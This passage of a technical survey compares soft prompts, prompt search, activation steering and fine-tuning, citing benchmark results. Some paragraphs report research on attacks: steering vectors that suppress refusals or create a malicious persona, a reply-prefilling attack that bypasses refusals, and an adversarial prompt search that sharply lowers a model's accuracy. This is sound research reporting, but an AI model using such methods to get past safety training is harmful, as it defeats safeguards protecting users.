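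This recipe needs far fewer vectors than the 2024 bound. For functions with bounded slope and inputs that vary in d dimensions, the average squared error with n vectors shrinks roughly as n^(−2/(2+d)). Halving the error takes four times as many vectors when d = 2 and 64 times as many when d = 10. The vectors also have to get larger as the prompt gets longer.

But Hsu and Lai's model reads only one content token besides the prompt, so the limitation on changing relative attention among content tokens doesn't apply. The theorem doesn't cover sorting or counting, which require comparisons between tokens. For a given single layer, *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* constructs datasets that the layer cannot memorize with a prompt of any length.

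### Prompting as conditioning

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, approach the question through what a model believes about its task instead of how attention works. A model that learns to predict text from many sources has to work out from the context which source it is dealing with. If training succeeds completely, its predictions match those of a Bayesian predictor:

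p(next token | context) = Σ p(next token | task, context) · p(task | context)

The sum runs over all the tasks in pretraining. A prompt is extra context, so it changes the probabilities of those tasks but doesn't add any tasks to the sum.

For example, suppose a model has trained on sequences of flips from many coins, each with its own probability of heads, and all probabilities were equally common. After h heads in n flips, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). A developer now wants it to predict a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. A prompt of one head and five tails brings the prediction to 2/8, or 0.25, but one more head would move it to 0.33. A prompt of 19 heads and 79 tails brings it to exactly 0.2, and one more head would move it only to 0.208. With a long enough prompt, the predictor puts almost all its probability on coins that land heads about 20%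 of the time. Genewein and colleagues show that such a prompt always exists for an ideal predictor when the target is a single task that had some probability in pretraining.

Prompting can fail when the target is a mixture of tasks. Suppose each sequence comes from one of two coins, with heads probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, chosen at random. The best predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly identifies the coin. After three heads and a tail, it predicts heads with a probability of 0.76, whereas the pretrained predictor gives 4/6, or 0.67. No prompt can fix this, because after any sequence of flips the pretrained predictor's distribution over the coin's heads probability has a single peak, and matching the target requires peaks at both 0.2 and 0.8. A prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails makes the predictions worse by concentrating that distribution around 0.5. After a prompt of ten heads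 and ten tails, the same three heads and a tail would move the prediction only to 14/26, or 0.54.

Prompting an ideal predictor also fails when the target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task. A coin whose probability of heads never came up in training isn't new in this sense, because the predictor can interpolate between the coins it was trained on. Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to say what would be new for a large language model, since nobody knows exactly which tasks its training data contain.

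### What happened with real networks

The Bayesian argument covers ideal predictors and prompts made of real tokens. A soft prompt doesn't correspond to any possible sequence of coin flips, so it might escape these limits. Genewein and colleagues tested this on a one-layer transformer and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary. They pretrained both on sequences of 100 flips from random coins, then tuned either a short prompt or the weights on sequences of 50 flips from the target.

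With a single coin as the target, a soft prompt of six vectors made both networks predict as well as possible. It still worked, with only minor losses, on sequences of 200 flips. None of the 64 possible text prompts of six flips did as well. The soft prompt put the network into a state that no six flips could have produced, and the network still ran normally from there. Most of the weight-tuning methods also did very well.

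With the two-coin mixture, soft prompts improved the predictions, but neither network reached the optimum. Lengthening the prompt to 25 vectors didn't help. Tuning all the weights reached the optimum, and so did LoRA on the transformer. The theory doesn't strictly apply to soft prompts, so this is an experimental finding about small networks, but it is what one would expect from the theory.

Weight tuning did better in this comparison, but it permanently changes the network unless the developer keeps a copy of the original weights, and it makes predictions worse on the pretraining tasks. Genewein and colleagues also point to studies of large language models in which information learned from the context generalized better than the same information trained into the weights. In such cases, tuning a prompt might work better than tuning the weights, even though in theory it can achieve less.

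### When text prompts are too short or too long

Text prompts have further limits because their tokens come from a fixed list. Yu and colleagues proved that deciding whether a good enough text prompt exists is NP-complete, even if the model always picks the most likely next token. They also proved that finding the best prompt within a length limit is NP-hard, and studied what text prompts can do once they are found.

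Very short prompts fail to control long answers because the answer dilutes the prompt's share of the attention, just as a long text dilutes a short prefix's. Yu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed transformer, a prompt's effect on the average loss per token disappears as the answer grows, if the prompt grows more slowly. There are also too few short prompts to produce every possible long answer, since each prompt can make only a limited number of answers likely and the number of possible answers grows exponentially with their length.

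The theorem is compatible with everyday experience, in which a few words such as "answer in French" can control a long reply. The loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct tokens before it. Once the first sentences are in French, the model will predict more French with or without the instruction, so a short prompt can control a long answer by determining how it starts.

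Very long prompts fail because the question gets too little of the model's attention. If attention is spread evenly over all tokens, a ten-token question after a 10,000-token prompt gets about 0.1% of it. Yu and colleagues proved that with a long enough prompt, a fixed transformer gives an answer nearly the same probability for any two questions of the same length that end in the same token. Lengthening the prompt therefore doesn't bring steady improvement the way adding parameters and training data does.

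Making a prompt's length proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues proved this only for some transformers. They recommend it as a practical rule. The theorems describe what happens as lengths grow without limit and don't give the length at which the problems begin for any particular model. A trained model also doesn't spread its attention evenly, and can pick out a short question that follows a long document.

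The team also asked how many examples a developer needs to be sure that a prompt will work on new questions. The number must grow in proportion to the prompt's length. For a prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, by their formula, a developer needs about 176,000 examples to be 95% confident that the success rate on new questions is within ten percentage points of the rate on the examples. This guarantee covers even the worst prompt a search could choose, so ordinary prompts can generalize from far fewer examples. But a search that tries many prompts on a small set of examples may well find one that works only on those examples.

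### Elicitation and learning

These results help to separate eliciting a behaviour the model has already learned from teaching it a new one. In the Bayesian account, elicitation shifts probability among tasks the model has already learned. In terms of attention, it selects computations that the frozen weights already perform. The model with four tasks is a clear case of elicitation, since it already did each task a quarter of the time and a single vector only had to select one of them. Sorting and then adding one is a less clear case, because the model had learned both steps but had never combined them.

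Learned inputs and weight updates can both elicit skills a model already has or teach it something new. Fine-tuning could also make the four-task model do just one of its tasks, and a soft prompt can contain new information, as the lookup-table vector does. Even so, the experiments suggest that in ordinary models, inputs mostly elicit existing skills. Petrov and colleagues (2023) conclude that if training a prefix for a task fails, the model probably lacks a skill the task needs. They also infer that when a hostile prompt gets a model to misbehave, safety training had hidden the behaviour without removing it.

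Training the same kind of input on a model with random weights can show whether an input has elicited something or taught it. Such a model has learned nothing, so any success must come from the input or from the design of the network. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used this test on prefixes meant to reveal what information GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, contains. On the model with random weights, the prefixes did barely better than always giving the most common label. A separate classifier trained on the model's activations did better than the prefixes on the random model but no better on the pretrained one. Most of the prefixes' success therefore came from what GPT-2 had learned, although they had picked up the most common label from their own training data.

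Genewein and colleagues ran a similar test with their coins, and it is a good borderline case because the result was different. They tuned a soft prompt of six vectors for an untrained transformer with random weights, which then made near-optimal predictions for both random coins and the two-coin mixture. They take this to mean that fairly complex procedures for learning from context are already available in an untrained transformer.

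This can't be elicitation in the strict sense, because the network had not learned anything. The information about the task came from 256,000 tuning sequences, and the optimizer stored it in 768 numbers. Those numbers did not have to contain a whole procedure for estimating the coin's bias, because attention already computes averages, and the average of the flips so far is most of what a predictor needs. The optimizer tuned the soft prompt to use that operation. The same method had very little effect on an untrained LSTM, which has no attention.

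The soft prompt for the untrained transformer also generalized poorly. Its predictions deteriorated rapidly beyond the 50 flips it had been tuned on, whereas the pretrained networks with a soft prompt for a single coin still did well at 200. This fits the idea that an elicited behaviour can draw on everything the model learned in pretraining, while a behaviour learned by the prompt can draw only on the tuning examples. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the right prediction for a single coin never changes.

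## Steering vectors and the line between input, activation and weight

A soft prompt affects a late layer only through the frozen layers before it, whereas activation steering adds a vector directly to that layer's activations. Ostermann and colleagues count activation steering as a third kind of adaptation, alongside prompting and fine-tuning.

### Computing and adding a steering vector

The usual recipe starts with two sets of texts that differ in one respect, such as requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The developer runs the model on both sets, records the activations h at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

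v = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

In later runs, the program replaces h with h + λv at every position, where λ sets the strength. In this example, a positive λ makes refusals more likely and a negative λ makes them less likely. A developer can also train v by gradient descent on example responses, or take it from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many labelled directions.

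A steering vector has the same width as one vector of a soft prompt, but it takes up no position in the text. A long text doesn't dilute it either, because steering shifts every token by the same amount.

The difference shrinks if the program steers only one token. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) steered the last token of the user's prompt and then let the model run normally, so that later tokens attended to the altered one much as they would to an instruction. They proved that for a single attention head, with everything else held fixed, a suitable change to one existing token exactly reproduces the effect of adding a prompt token. The proof requires a direction that changes the token's key without changing its value. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering one to five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering all of them, and did less damage to general abilities.

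### Steering as a changed bias

Many layers compute Wh + b, where h is the layer's input, W is a weight matrix and b is a bias vector, which is also part of the weights. Adding a steering vector v, scaled by λ, to the output at every position gives Wh + (b + λv), the same result as changing the bias to b + λv. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) use this in *Why Steering Works* to put several methods into one formula. Constant steering changes b, while LoRA changes W, so its effect depends on h. A constant steering vector is therefore equivalent to a very small weight update that changes only the bias. The practical difference is that a program can change λ between requests or steer only some of the tokens.

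Steering vectors, LoRA updates and direct weight updates also have similar side effects. When the team increased the strength of each, the preference for the target concept rose and then levelled off. The probability of a coherent, relevant answer was highest near zero strength and fell in both directions. They attribute this drop to activations leaving the region that the model learned to process in training.

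Steering can also depend on the activation, for instance by passing h through a small trained network and adding the result to h, which amounts to adding small layers to the model. In *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) trained 0.04% as many parameters as full fine-tuning and came within 0.2 to 0.9% of its accuracy on average.

Even this kind of steering differs from fine-tuning. Suppose a block outputs x + F(x), where F(x) is x for positive numbers and zero otherwise. The block turns 1 into 2 and leaves −1 as it is, but the developer wants it to double both. Rescaling F doesn't change the result for −1, where F is zero. Rescaling the block's whole output can't correct that result without changing the result for 1, which is already right. Scaling F to zero and then doubling the output gives the right result for both. Adila and colleagues found that training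 weights and steering together beat either alone by up to 3.8%, provided that a constraint kept the two from learning the same thing.

### Steered states that match no prompt

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) proved in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, almost surely, no prompt can put a model into the same internal state as steering does.

Prompts are countable, meaning one could in principle list them one after another. Each prompt gives one activation vector at a given layer and position, so prompts reach only scattered points in a continuous space. Steering moves the activation away from one of these points, and it would land exactly on another only by coincidence.

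Counting alone doesn't rule out such a coincidence, because developers compute v from the model's own activations. Mishra and colleagues therefore treat the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt as a function of the model's weights. In a transformer built from smooth functions, this distance is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights that has probability zero. They rule out the first case by constructing an example of weights for which the distance isn't zero. There are only countably many pairs of prompts, so the probability that any pair matches is also zero.

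The team also proved that if a vector is chosen to force a match at one position, the match almost surely breaks at the next. "Almost surely" here means with probability 1 over the random weights from which training starts, and an earlier result extends the argument to trained models. The theorem doesn't cover quantized models, whose numbers are rounded to save memory.

They then tried to find prompts that matched the steered activations in three open models with about a billion weights or fewer. One steering vector suppressed refusals and another produced a malicious persona. A search that tries every token at each position recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but failed at the first token for all the steered activations. Taking the nearest token at each position mostly returned the original prompt, which produced the ordinary reply. Preliminary attempts with GEPA and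 with up to 15 soft tokens also failed. Better training might succeed with soft tokens, because they are continuous and the theorem does not apply to them.

### Why similar behaviour remains possible

Mishra and colleagues mostly limit their claim to internal states, but in one place they write that no real prompt produces the steered behaviour. The theorem doesn't support this, because it applies equally to a steering vector a billionth as long, which would also put the model into a state no prompt can reach but would hardly ever change a word of the reply. The proof builds on an earlier result that any two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. This includes prompts like "Answer in French" and "Please answer in French", even though their replies may be identical.

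In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) illustrate how much activations can differ without a change in behaviour. They trained a steering method to imitate a prompt that makes Llama 3.2 3B sycophantic. From the tenth layer on, steering produced activations closer to the original prompt's than a differently worded prompt for the same trait did.

In one of Mishra and colleagues' experiments, text and steering led to similar behaviour through different internal states. Given 32 or 64 examples of harmful requests being answered, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They leave it to future work to determine how close a prompt can bring a model to a steered state.

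Their practical warning is still sound: success with steering is poor evidence that a user could get the same result by typing. They compared steering with a simple attack that controls how the reply begins. On Llama 3 8B, the attack got past refusals 93% of the time and steering 99%. On a version trained to resist manipulation of its activations, the figures were 0% and 91%. (One failed attack doesn't show that every text would fail.)

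### Context as a change of weights

Inputs and weights are also less distinct than they look. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that, within a transformer block, context has the same effect as a change to the next weight matrix.

Consider a block without skip connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. Let a be the attention output for a query token without the context, and a′ the output with it. The matrix W comes next. The block will behave without the context as it did with it if W changes by some ΔW such that

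(W + ΔW)a = Wa′

This requires ΔW·a = W(a′ − a), and one solution is

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying ΔW by a produces the factor aᵀa, which equals ‖a‖² and cancels the denominator. ΔW has rank one because it is a column times a row. Dherin and colleagues show that it is the smallest solution, measured by the sum of its squared entries, and that it has no effect on vectors perpendicular to a.

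For example, let W have rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), and let the context be one token with value (3, 1). For a first query, a = (1, 1) and the context gets half the attention, so a′ = (2, 1) and Wa′ = (4, 7). The formula gives a ΔW with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (1.5, 1.5). Adding it to W gives a matrix with rows (1.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 2.5), and multiplying that matrix by (1, 1) also gives (4, 7).

For a second query, a = (1, −1) and the context gets a quarter of the attention, so a′ = (1.5, −0.5) and Wa′ = (0.5, 4). ΔW has rows (0.75, −0.75) and (1, −1), and W + ΔW maps (1, −1) to the same output, (0.5, 4). The first query's ΔW would have no effect on this query, because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular.

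One fixed prompt therefore acts as a different weight change for each input and for each new token of the reply. This is because the share of attention that this one-token context receives depends on the query. If the share were the same for every query, a single update that scaled down the weights and added a bias would work for all of them. With a longer context, the mix of values also depends on the query.

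Skip connections add a second part to the formula, a vector that works much like a steering vector. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) also derives a rank-one weight change combined with a bias change. Dherin and colleagues checked the full formula on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, and the two computations agreed to about 10⁻⁶. They also fitted one fixed weight change to a context, using up to 100 queries. In a one-layer model, its error on new queries shrank as they fitted it to more queries, so a fixed update can approximate a prompt, at least on a toy task.

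The equivalence holds for any weights and any context, even in an untrained model, so it is not evidence that the model learns anything from the context. It also doesn't mean that prompts can do everything fine-tuning can, because the model's frozen attention still has to produce a′.

### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning on the same concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared the three approaches on 500 concepts, using the versions of Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. The task was to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to unrelated instructions. The steering and fine-tuning methods learned from up to 144 examples per concept. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction from the concept's description.

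Another language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero. Averaged over both models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894, LoRA 0.615 and difference-in-means steering 0.239.

Heyman and Vandeputte later developed a steering method that outperformed prompting on this benchmark. They had noticed that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering shifts them all equally. Their method calculates a steering strength for each token from its activation, steers in every layer, and learns to reproduce the activations a prompt causes. Most of the gain came from answers expressing the concept more strongly, and on the smaller model the answers became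 noticeably less relevant.

In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined such side effects for 23 methods on the same two models. They also tested the models' knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks. No steering method expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting without also having worse side effects overall.

The first two columns of the table give AxBench scores for steering at layer 20, or at all layers for the prompt-imitating method. The other three, from Yang and colleagues' tests on the smaller model, show changes from the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2.

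| Method | AxBench, 2B | AxBench, 9B | Concept gain | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | not tested | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Prompt-imitating steering | 0.87 | 1.12 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference-in-means steering | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

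Fine-tuning and the best steering method both pushed the concept harder than the prompt did, and both lost more relevance. (The figures for full fine-tuning are less certain, because both teams trained it on only 20 concepts.)

These benchmarks suit prompting well because every concept comes with a short description and the models have already learned to follow instructions. Steering controlled the format better than prompting when Zhu and Zhu tried to get models to give the answer to a maths problem in plain text, instead of in a box as they usually do. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026), steering matched or beat prompting when the target behaviour was broad, but did much worse when it was more specific.

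Combining prompting and steering can work better than using either alone. On Heyman and Vandeputte's test of formatting instructions, the larger Gemma model complied 93.1% of the time with a prompt and steering combined, compared with 85.7% with a prompt alone and 71.9% with the best steering method alone.

A language model wrote the prompts in both AxBench and its successor, and nobody optimized them against the score, so the results may understate how well prompts optimized that way could perform.

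## How far learned inputs move task performance

Two methods can score differently on the same task for three reasons. One may be able to express a solution that the other can't, its search may find good solutions in fewer attempts, or it may get more information from each attempt. The expressiveness theorems cover only the first. A difference in benchmark scores can reflect all three, so interpreting it requires knowing what each experiment held equal.

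### Catching up with full fine-tuning

In 2021, Lester and colleagues compared soft prompts with full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, using five sizes of T5. Soft prompts did worse on the smaller models, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and disappeared at 11 billion weights. At that size, even a single learned vector gave strong results, whereas most of the smaller models needed more than one.

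Both methods learned from the same training sets, but fine-tuning adjusted over 20,000 times as many parameters per task. Soft prompts also did far better than written ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, scored 71.8 from a written prompt with a few worked examples, and a soft prompt beat that on a T5 model less than a 220th of the size. (The soft prompt had the advantage of learning from the full training sets.)

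Later methods also closed much of the gap with full fine-tuning on smaller models. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, P-Tuning v2 performs about as well as full fine-tuning on models with 330 million to 10 billion parameters, though it can fall behind on tasks that require labeling every word, especially with the smaller models. Prefix tuning does well with few examples but trails full fine-tuning on large datasets, perhaps because a small input can't hold all the information that could be learned from them.

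### Learning from ten images

*Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared soft prompts with LoRA when examples are scarce. Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, had to find objects in images from 20 domains, with ten annotated images for each domain. The score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the model finds the right objects and draws accurate boxes around them. DetPO, in the table, is a text-prompt search designed for this kind of task.

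| Method | Parameters trained | All domains | Aerial | Sports | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | 0 | 10.8 | 6.4 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| Handwritten instructions | 0 | 11.3 | 7.4 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| GEPA | 0 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.8 | 0.1 |
| DetPO | 0 | 12.5 | 8.6 | 11.0 | 0.1 |
| Soft prompt, 1 to 3 vectors | 7,168 on average | 14.2 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 174.6 million | 14.2 | 20.2 | 9.6 | 0.7 |
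| Specialist detector, fine-tuned | 172 million | 35.7 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 35.3 |

The soft prompt and LoRA tied overall, but LoRA was much better on aerial images and worse on sports. The tie is uncertain because each figure comes from a single training run, and repeat runs with different random seeds varied by 20 to 28%. The team also chose the soft prompt's length separately for each domain but used one LoRA rank for all of them.

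On medical images, neither learned inputs nor LoRA helped Qwen, although the specialist detector learned a lot from the same ten images. The researchers conclude that Qwen lacks the medical knowledge. Since LoRA failed too, the failure isn't specific to learned inputs.

The soft prompt did well only when its learned vectors were placed between the image and the text. On nine of the datasets, the average score was 8.9 without the vectors, 9.6 with them at the front and 12.4 with them between the image and the text. In that middle position they can attend to the image, which they can't do from the front.

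Prompt length also mattered. On one dataset, a prompt of eight vectors cut the score from 27.6 to 5.9. A developer can try several lengths and keep the best, but ten images are too few to choose reliably. When the team repeated the work on Google's Gemma 4 12B, the settings that scored best on held-out images had an average advantage of 11.0 points on those images but only 0.8 on the test set.

### Matching human ratings

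Language models often grade the outputs of other models, and soft prompts can bring their grades closer to people's. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) had four open models rate chatbot replies from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalization. They trained 32 vectors for each model and quality on 9,615 human-rated replies, and placed these vectors before a short written rubric. They measured agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.

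Agreement with human ratings rose in all 12 combinations of model and quality. For the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, alpha on toxicity rose from −0.754 to 0.735. With soft prompts, the nine-billion-parameter version agreed with people more closely on all three qualities than two hosted OpenAI models, though the OpenAI models were not trained on these ratings.

Gains this large are mostly due to the models' poor initial performance. Llama 3.1 8B partly reversed the toxicity scale, and flipping its grades would have raised alpha from −0.539 to 0.391. Giving Qwen 3.5 9B the longer guideline written for the human raters raised its alpha from −0.398 to 0.757 without any training. Soft prompts beat the guideline for every model and quality, but the researchers used the test set to choose the better of two starting points, which inflates the result slightly. They didn't compare soft prompts with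 LoRA.

### Reinforcement learning on a soft prompt

On mathematical reasoning, soft prompts are still well behind weight training. Xu and colleagues compared the two by training soft prompts and, separately, all of a model's weights with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores each response against the average for its group. Both methods used the same roughly 7,500 training problems and the same reward for correct answers, although the best soft-prompt variant also had a small extra reward for keeping its prompts distinct.

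On a test of 500 competition problems, Qwen3-8B averaged 33.7% accuracy before training, 41.0% with trained soft prompts and 65.3% after training all its weights. The soft prompts started from written strategies that scored 33.6% by themselves, so the soft prompts' improvement came from training them.

Soft prompts did better when the model had several attempts at each problem. With four attempts, Qwen3-8B solved 58.6% of the problems at least once before training, 67.2% with soft prompts and 74.2% with trained weights. On the four-billion-parameter version, soft prompts and weight training tied at 69.2%, and with more than four attempts soft prompts did better. The attempts were split between two prompts that favoured different strategies, which probably helped the model solve a problem at least once even though each attempt was less reliable.

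Soft-prompt training and weight training used the same problems and the same reward for correctness, so richer feedback can't explain why weight training was so far ahead on average accuracy. Either soft prompts can't express what the weights learned, or GRPO failed to find soft prompts that do. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and the soft prompts also had much less GPU time. Xu and colleagues suggest using trained soft prompts as a starting point for later reinforcement learning on the weights, but haven't tested this.

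### GEPA against GRPO

Searching over text gave a very different result. Agrawal and colleagues ran GRPO and GEPA on six tasks with Qwen3 8B. They gave GRPO 24,000 runs of the system per task and GEPA far fewer. Four of the tasks were answering questions that draw on several documents (HotpotQA), following instructions precisely (IFBench), checking claims against sources (HoVer), and using an outside model without passing on private details (PUPA). The other two were mathematics tests.

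| Task | Untuned | GRPO | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| IFBench | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA outscored GRPO on five of the six tasks, and by about six points on average. It needed 243 to 1,179 runs to match GRPO's best validation score on each task. The often-quoted figure of 35 times fewer runs comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 runs. GRPO scored higher only on AIME, where its six-point lead is weak evidence because it amounts to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems.

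GRPO trained LoRA updates in these experiments, but the team got a similar result when it trained all the weights. The difference between GRPO and GEPA almost certainly came from the search and from GEPA's richer feedback. GRPO's gain of only one point on HotpotQA is unlikely to reflect a limit on what weights can express. Agrawal and colleagues note that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands of runs for GRPO, so its results after 24,000 may be a poor guide to how far it could eventually get.

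The experiment therefore controls for neither feedback nor the number of runs. It still shows that searching for a prompt can be the better choice when runs are expensive and the grader can return explanations with its scores.

Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran GEPA on the same six tasks with the original code and default settings. GEPA again helped Qwen3 8B, by 11.4 points on average compared with 9.6 in the original. But on AIME the untuned model scored 47.3, 20 points higher than in the original and well above GRPO's original score after training. Chen didn't rerun GRPO, so the replication doesn't show whether GRPO would also have gained from the higher starting point. Differences in set-up evidently can matter more than the choice between the two methods.

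Prompts that GEPA optimizes for one model can also improve another. Prompts that Qwen3 8B wrote and tested on itself raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 mini directly. Most of what the search found must therefore have been about the tasks rather than about Qwen3 8B.

Prompt search still helps some models that already do well. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a single optimization run with GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on 250 mathematics problems from 85.2% to 90.8%. A hand-engineered prompt raised it by two points, which could have been chance.

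Learned inputs can lower performance more easily than they can raise it. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's objective to search for harmless-looking text that would lower GPT-5 mini's accuracy on AIME. Adding a few sentences of trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to the usual instructions cut accuracy from 76% to 10%. The model usually ended by copying the answer placeholder instead of filling it in.

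### Simpler searches

Chen tested whether GEPA's advantage over GRPO depends on its elaborate search procedure by trying a much simpler method. In each round, a language model sees a few random training examples and writes a prompt, and the program keeps the prompt if it beats the best one so far on 15 to 50 validation examples. The method never analyses mistakes or revises an earlier prompt.

On GPT-4.1 mini, the simple method matched GEPA's average score with 55% fewer runs. It did well on instruction-following, but GEPA was six points ahead on HotpotQA and better on LiveBench-Math, so analysing mistakes seems to help when the task takes more reasoning. The comparison rests on one random seed, and the budgets differ from task to task. On HoVer, the simple method did poorly with a small budget, and Chen instead reported the result from a larger budget of 7,068 runs, about as many as GEPA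 used.

*Naive Prompt Optimization* (Chang and Chen, 2026) keeps the feedback but drops the pool of competing prompts. After each round, a teacher model uses the results to revise a single prompt. This method matched or beat GEPA with fewer runs, and its advantage grew with stronger teachers. Chang and Chen infer that a good teacher can partly replace a complicated search. In interactive games, the method did about as well as GEPA, but GRPO beat prompt optimization on some games, whereas it had won on only one of the six tasks above.

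Other experiments from 2026 vary one factor at a time:

- **Search:** *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) let an AI agent decide for itself which prompts to try and when to go back to an earlier one. It beat GEPA on every task with the same number of calls to the model being optimized and the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing the prompts.
- **Feedback:** *AdaGEPA* (2026) changed how GEPA selects the feedback it learns from. With half the runs, it found prompts that scored 7.7 points higher than standard GEPA's on new dialogues, in a task that involves keeping track of what a customer wants.
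- **Data:** *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) gave a coding agent and GEPA the same fixed pool of data. One pass by the agent improved the average over four benchmarks by 16.6 points, compared with 10.9 for GEPA. When GEPA also got a validation set and could run new trials, it overtook the agent on a retail customer-service task, with 46.7 against 40.0. On a telecom version it stayed below the untuned prompt either way.

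A search can also appear to succeed when it hasn't. *Asking for What Was Never Requested* (2026) used GEPA to optimize a prompt for a model that asks questions. The first search seemed to produce a gain of 87%, but the team measured it on the same tasks it used to pick the winning prompt. On 24 fresh tasks, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The winning prompt was also longer than the original, and padding the original to the same length with meaningless text worked just as well.

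### Storing a document in a prefix

Learned inputs can supply information as well as bring out skills. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) trained prefixes to replace documents of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. The model first generates both sides of a conversation about a passage it has been given. The optimizer then adjusts the prefix until the model gives nearly the same probabilities for each next token with the prefix as it did with the passage.

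Across the benchmarks, prefixes trained on a document worked as well as putting the document in the context and used 38.6 times less memory. In one test, Llama 8B had to translate from Kalamang, a language with very little written material, using a textbook too long for its context. A prefix trained on the whole book scored 11.0 points higher than putting the first 130,000 tokens in the context, on a measure of how closely the translations match reference ones. This is possible in theory because a document in the context also reaches the frozen model only as keys and values.

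When each used about 0.6 GB of memory, the prefix beat a LoRA update by 4.5 points on the translation task. Matching memory makes this one of the fairer comparisons between an input and a weight update.

The team also varied the training while leaving the kind of prefix unchanged, which rules out expressiveness as the cause of any difference:

- Training the prefix to match the full set of probabilities scored 33.5 on translation. Training it on the same conversations to predict only the next token scored 24.9.
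- On questions about patients' medical records, accuracy was 29.9% when training started from random numbers, 51.3% from the keys and values of random tokens, and 55.3% from those of the document's opening.

The first difference comes from richer feedback and the second from an easier search. Both are larger than the gap between the prefix and LoRA, so a poor result for a prefix may only reflect bad training. Good training takes a lot of compute, though. A prefix for Llama 8B took about half an hour on eight H100 GPUs, so training one is worthwhile only when many people ask about the same document.

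### Forgetting other skills

Adapting a model to one task can make it worse at others. In the object-detection study, the LoRA update that tied with the soft prompt cut the model's score on general questions about images by 35%, and a larger update cut it by 56%. The researchers report no loss for the soft prompt, but they left it out when they asked the general questions and kept the LoRA update switched on. A developer who can remove a soft prompt for unrelated requests can usually switch off an unmerged LoRA update too, and then neither method causes forgetting.

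Eyuboglu and colleagues made the fairer comparison by testing general knowledge with either the prefix or the LoRA update in use. As they increased the LoRA update from 0.15 to 1.06 GB, accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 54.7% to 45.3%. Increasing the prefix from 0.15 to 0.96 GB lowered accuracy only from 54.7% to 54.3%. This is good evidence that prefixes interfere less than LoRA updates with unrelated skills, at least when used to store a document.

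Weight updates don't always cause forgetting. A small, rank-4 LoRA update trained on one domain did not measurably affect the detection model's ability to locate objects from a description. In Xu and colleagues' tests of instruction following, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose slightly after mathematics training, from 27.3% to 30.6% with their soft prompts and to 31.2% with all the weights trained.

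While in use, a learned input can also make a model worse at a task it could already do. The object-detection team tried soft prompts on a robot-control model, using ten demonstrations of each of three manipulation tasks. On the two tasks the model could barely do, the prompts matched or beat LoRA. On the third, which it could already do, LoRA improved performance and the soft prompt reduced it.

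## Learned inputs used for alignment: helpfulness, refusal and resistance to attack

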